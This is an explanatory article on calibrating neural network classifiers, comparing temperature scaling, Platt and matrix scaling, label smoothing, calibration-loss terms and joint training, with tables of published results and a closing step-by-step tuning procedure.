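So overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out over the whole set, with more weight on answers that have a large lead, but not necessarily at each level of confidence. Here the most certain answers end up 8 points underconfident, and the least certain 19 points overconfident. With ten predictions, this pattern could easily be chance, but with ten thousand it would be a real error that no temperature could remove.

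### How much error recalibration removes

For many image networks, temperature scaling is nearly enough, even though it adjusts only one number. In a comparison by Hekler and colleagues, it removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error on ImageNet but hardly improved the Swin transformer's calibration. More flexible methods did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet. On four medical datasets, temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods, but recalibration helped less on three of the four.

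*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compares dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model, and scores each method by how much it lowers the Brier score on test data. Recalibration can't lower the refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration. Blurring the distinction between safe and doubtful answers raises the Brier score.

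They included the raw scores in the comparison. For image networks with more than two classes, the raw scores beat fewer than a fifth of the recalibration methods on average. For common two-class models of tabular data, they beat about half, and even the best method won only about 60% of its comparisons. Recalibration had little to repair there, even though those models' settings had been chosen in a search by AUC, which ignores the size of the scores. But six of the eight kinds of model weren't neural networks, so this is weak evidence about networks. In the drug-activity experiment, selecting networks by AUC considerably damaged their calibration.

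For two classes, the best methods in *CalArena* fit a smooth logistic curve with a few parameters, as Platt scaling does. Another option for many classes is matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. This requires fitting K(K+1) parameters for K classes, or 10,100 for CIFAR-100. Plain matrix scaling hardly improved on temperature scaling because it overfitted. A version with penalties adapted to the number of classes and examples ranked first.

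### Errors that recalibration leaves behind

Methods that use only the scores cannot detect some errors. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 1,000 scans from one hospital and 1,000 from another, and is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its overall calibration is perfect and the best temperature is 1. But its scores are off by ten percentage points at each hospital. Correcting them requires knowing where each scan came from, for example to apply a separate temperature for each hospital.

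Other errors are visible in the scores, but rescaling the logits can't correct them. If every logit for "ill" is too high by 1, a reported 0.88 should be 0.73 and a reported 0.12 should be 0.05. The model is overconfident when it answers "ill" and underconfident when it answers "healthy". Changing the temperature moves both scores towards 0.5 or both away from it, so it improves one and makes the other worse. Platt scaling can correct both by subtracting 1 from the logit. Label smoothing causes a different error, in which the most certain answers need a larger correction than a single temperature can give them.

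### Better calibrated at first, worse in the end

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang tested whether methods that limit confidence during training still help if someone recalibrates the network afterwards. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller convolutional network on newsgroup posts, five times each. They compared ordinary log loss with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits. The table shows the ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

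| Dataset | Ordinary log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Ordinary training had the highest ECE on all four datasets before temperature scaling. Afterwards it had the lowest on three of them, tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and the logit penalty had the lowest on the newsgroup posts. Wang and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. Ordinary training then had the lowest ECE on all four datasets, although its lead over label smoothing on SVHN was only 0.02 points.

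Wang and colleagues biased the comparison by choosing the strength of each method by its ECE on the test data before recalibration. This made the methods look better than they should before recalibration, but it may have made them look worse than they should afterward, because weaker smoothing generally left a lower ECE at the best temperature.

The fitted temperatures help explain the reversal. On CIFAR-10 the temperature was 2.51 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for the smoothed one. The smoothed logits already had about the right overall scale, so rescaling couldn't fix the error that remained. Even after temperature scaling, the smoothed network was overconfident on its less certain answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods match the average confidence to the average accuracy without getting individual scores right. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization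 and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) similarly describes label smoothing as only reducing the confidence of all predictions.

They also looked at whether the networks still distinguished easy images from hard ones. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, since images learned later are presumably harder. In the ordinary network, the top logits varied widely, and their typical values differed between images learned at different times. With smoothing or the logit penalty, nearly all the top logits fell in a narrow band, regardless of the image's difficulty. Recalibration needs the logits of easy and hard images to differ in order to lower the right scores.

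If limiting confidence removes useful information, rewarding confidence might preserve more of it. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by (1 + p)^γ to give extra weight to examples on which the network is already confident. This generally made the raw scores more overconfident, but after temperature scaling they had a lower ECE than scores from ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets. The inverse loss didn't help on SVHN, and a mild version of ordinary focal loss was best on the newsgroup posts, so no loss always produces the scores that temperature scaling can repair best.

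Later results for label smoothing mostly agree. Horowitz and Gal's smoothed networks had a higher ECE after temperature scaling on at least eight of eleven tasks, and Minderer and colleagues found the same for EfficientNet on ImageNet. But the finding doesn't hold for every method of calibrating a network during training.

### Adding a calibration term to the loss

The counterexample comes from Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*. They trained networks on the log loss plus a weighted measure of calibration error called the expected squared difference. To calculate it, pick a confidence level α, take all the predictions with a confidence c of at most α, and compare the number of right answers with the sum of the confidences. Dividing by the total number of predictions gives

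$$d(\alpha) = E\bigl[\mathbf{1}(c \le \alpha)\,(r - c)\bigr]$$

The measure is the average of d(α)² over the network's own confidence scores α. It is zero only for perfect calibration and needs no bins.

The network soon becomes well calibrated on the examples that the log loss is fitting, so a calibration term has little effect on them. Yoon and colleagues therefore reserved 10% of the training data for the calibration term. The table compares ordinary training with the new loss.

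| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.8% → 98.6% | 0.9% → 0.3% | 0.31% → 0.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% → 92.1% | 5.5% → 3.1% | 1.89% → 1.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4% → 67.4% | 23.8% → 13.6% | 5.74% → 4.85% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 75.8% → 74.6% | 10.3% → 1.8% | 2.51% → 1.72% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 90.2% → 89.3% | 4.2% → 1.0% | 1.04% → 0.73% |
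| ANLI (harder sentence pairs) | 49.4% → 48.0% | 35.9% → 28.8% | 4.16% → 3.49% |

Even after temperature scaling, the networks trained with the calibration term had a lower ECE on all six datasets, whereas label smoothing usually led to a higher ECE. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The main results don't include a proper loss, so they don't show whether the new networks separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

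The calibration term lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Part of that drop may occur because the log loss no longer uses 10% of the training data. Temperature scaling does not lower accuracy, and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ANLI it reduced the ordinary network's ECE more than the calibration term alone did. For most purposes, the calibration term's remaining benefit after temperature scaling seems too small to justify losing a point of accuracy.

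In tests on CIFAR-100, Yoon and colleagues also tried adding ECE itself to the loss. This lowered ECE from 22.4% to 14.6% with batches of 512 images, but with batches of 128, ECE was 21.0%. This is probably because the random gaps between confidence and accuracy in a small batch are large enough to hide the real ones.

*Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization* (Wang and Golebiowski, 2024) uses a second network to set the strength of the focal loss for each training example. The second network learns from a smooth version of expected calibration error (ECE), measured on validation data. This method adds another network to train and makes the validation data part of the training.

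### Training the classifier and the calibrator together

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) proposes a simpler method, which builds the calibrator into the network and trains both together on the same data with the ordinary log loss, but gives the calibrator a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, the network's last layer serves as the calibrator, so the method adds no weights. On CIFAR-100, that layer's learning rate was a hundredth of the rate used for the other layers. The method needs no separate calibration data and adds only one hyperparameter.

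The table shows their results for a 101-layer ResNet.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling | Joint training: accuracy | Joint training: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 95.8% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 89.9% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 2.98 | 1.78 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

The CIFAR-100 result comes from an unfair comparison. The ordinary networks used a fixed learning rate of 0.0001. The jointly trained ones used a tuned rate that fell by a factor of ten every ten epochs, so they practically stopped learning within the first 40 of their 300 epochs. Stopping that early limits the growth of the logits even without a slow last layer. To isolate the effect of the slow last layer, someone would have to train the ordinary networks with the same schedule.

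Temperature scaling also did unusually badly on CIFAR-100, where it lowered ECE only from 26.6% to 18.9%. Wang and colleagues lowered it from 19.5% to 1.35% on the same dataset. One possible reason is that Kalampalikis and colleagues used the original 2017 code for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues report that existing programs sometimes miss the best temperature because of how they choose their step sizes.

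On CIFAR-10, ordinary training followed by matrix scaling beat every form of joint training, with a log loss of 0.28 and an accuracy of 90.7%. Joint training is more attractive when one network performs many tasks. In a test with 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, it removed the need to fit 40 separate calibrators and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (90.8% against 89.9%).

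### Recalibrated scores on shifted data

Recalibration assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Hekler and colleagues fitted each method on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then applied it to damaged or unusual ones. For the newer models, recalibration still helped when the damage was mild, but it helped less as the damage got worse. At the two highest of the five damage levels, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer models, by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with its raw scores, and every other method they tried raised it too.

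Recalibration greatly improved ConvNeXt's confidence scores on newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) but worsened them on photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A). It improved the scores of the ResNet and the vision transformer on both sets.

The direction of the original error probably explains this difference. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. That also helps on shifted data, where such models become even more overconfident. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence even though its accuracy will drop on shifted data. In the previous section's example, a model was right on 86% of ordinary photographs with an average confidence of 77%. If we treat these averages as a single two-class prediction, a temperature of about 0.67 corrects the gap. The table shows the effect of this temperature on damaged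 photographs.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Damaged | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Badly damaged | 60% | 65% | 72% |

On the damaged photographs, the model's confidence is 4 points too low before recalibration and 4 points too high afterward. On the badly damaged ones, recalibration increases the overconfidence from 5 points to 12.

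Performance on shifted data is the best argument for calibrating a network during training. Yoon and colleagues report that networks trained with a calibration term stay better calibrated on such data, as Karandikar and colleagues had found earlier. In the experiments by Kalampalikis and colleagues, label smoothing had a lower log loss on damaged CIFAR-10 images than ordinary training with temperature scaling (1.03 against 1.19). But joint training did worse than both, at 1.57, and its accuracy on those images was 68.8% instead of 74.3%. Good scores on ordinary data therefore don't guarantee good scores on shifted data, whichever method produced them.

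### Small calibration sets and reused ones

A simple case shows how much data temperature scaling needs. If a two-class model gives every answer the same confidence, fitting the temperature sets that confidence to the share of correct answers in the calibration set. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation of that share is 4 percentage points with 100 examples, 1.3 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 5,000. Fitting on 100 examples is enough to improve a model that is 15 points overconfident, but could easily worsen one that is off by only two points.

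This agrees with the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which temperature scaling worked well even with the smaller validation sets, while histogram binning needed more examples.

Methods with many parameters can fail badly. Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted matrix scaling's 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 validation images. The fit didn't converge, accuracy dropped from 65% to 46%, and ECE rose to 50%. On CIFAR-10, where they had 10,000 images for 110 parameters, the same method gave the best result.

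Many researchers use the same validation set to choose a model and to recalibrate it. Berta and colleagues, for example, used one set for stopping, tuning and recalibration in their tabular experiments. The selected model's validation accuracy may be inflated because it was chosen partly by luck. Recalibration then matches the model's confidence to the inflated accuracy, which leaves it slightly overconfident on new data. If two candidates disagree on 10% of the cases, the measured difference in their accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 validation cases and 1.4 points with 500. Reusing the data therefore does little harm with thousands of cases. With a few hundred, it is safer to fit the temperature on data not used in the search, or to use cross-validation.

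### Why a search shouldn't select by ECE

A search for good settings can aim for both high accuracy and low ECE. To choose the weight of their calibration term, Yoon and colleagues took the setting with the lowest ECE among those that lost less than 1.5% accuracy on the validation data. The loss can exceed that limit on new data, as it did with one of the rival calibration terms they tested, where accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test set fell by 1.9 points.

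Another option is to keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and calibration, and let the user choose among them. The user still has to weigh the two measures, but nobody has to decide in advance how much accuracy to trade for calibration.

Both approaches share a weakness of ECE. A model that always reports how common each class is, like the clinic model that gave every patient 0.30, is calibrated but useless. A search that scores models on both accuracy and ECE would usually reject it for its low accuracy. But a network can keep its answers and report its overall accuracy as its confidence in every one. Its accuracy doesn't change and its ECE is close to zero, yet its scores no longer distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones. Kalampalikis and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chidambaram and Ge that such a trivial predictor can beat real recalibration methods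 on standard calibration measures.

A milder form of this appears in *CalArena*, where binning methods ranked well by ECE but often had worse Brier scores than the raw scores did. Proper losses, such as the log loss and Brier score, avoid the problem because they penalize the loss of information. It is therefore safer to optimize accuracy together with one of these losses, measured after recalibration.

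### A procedure for tuning a classifier whose scores matter

1. Hold out validation data that resemble what the model will meet in use, and a separate test set. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration on ordinary photographs could backfire on very different ones. With fewer than about a thousand validation cases, keep some of them out of the search for the final recalibration.
2. Include settings without label smoothing in the search. Wang and colleagues found that smoothed networks usually had the worse scores after recalibration, even when their raw scores were better.
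3. Fit a temperature for every candidate and select by the log loss that remains. In the experiments on photographs and large tabular datasets, this usually led to a lower final loss than selecting by raw log loss or by accuracy. If the answers matter more than the scores, look at accuracy as well.
4. Recalibrate the winner with a method that has few parameters. Platt scaling did well for two classes in *CalArena*, and temperature scaling is a safe start for more. Use matrix scaling only with a suitable penalty or far more examples than parameters, since it collapsed on CIFAR-100.
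5. Compare the Brier score or log loss on the test set before and after recalibration, and keep the raw scores if they are better. Use the reliability diagram and ECE to see where the remaining errors are, because a low ECE can hide a loss of information.
6. Repeat the comparison on shifted data, such as images from another hospital or camera. This matters most if the fitted temperature is below 1, because raising the confidence of an underconfident model can make it overconfident when its accuracy drops.
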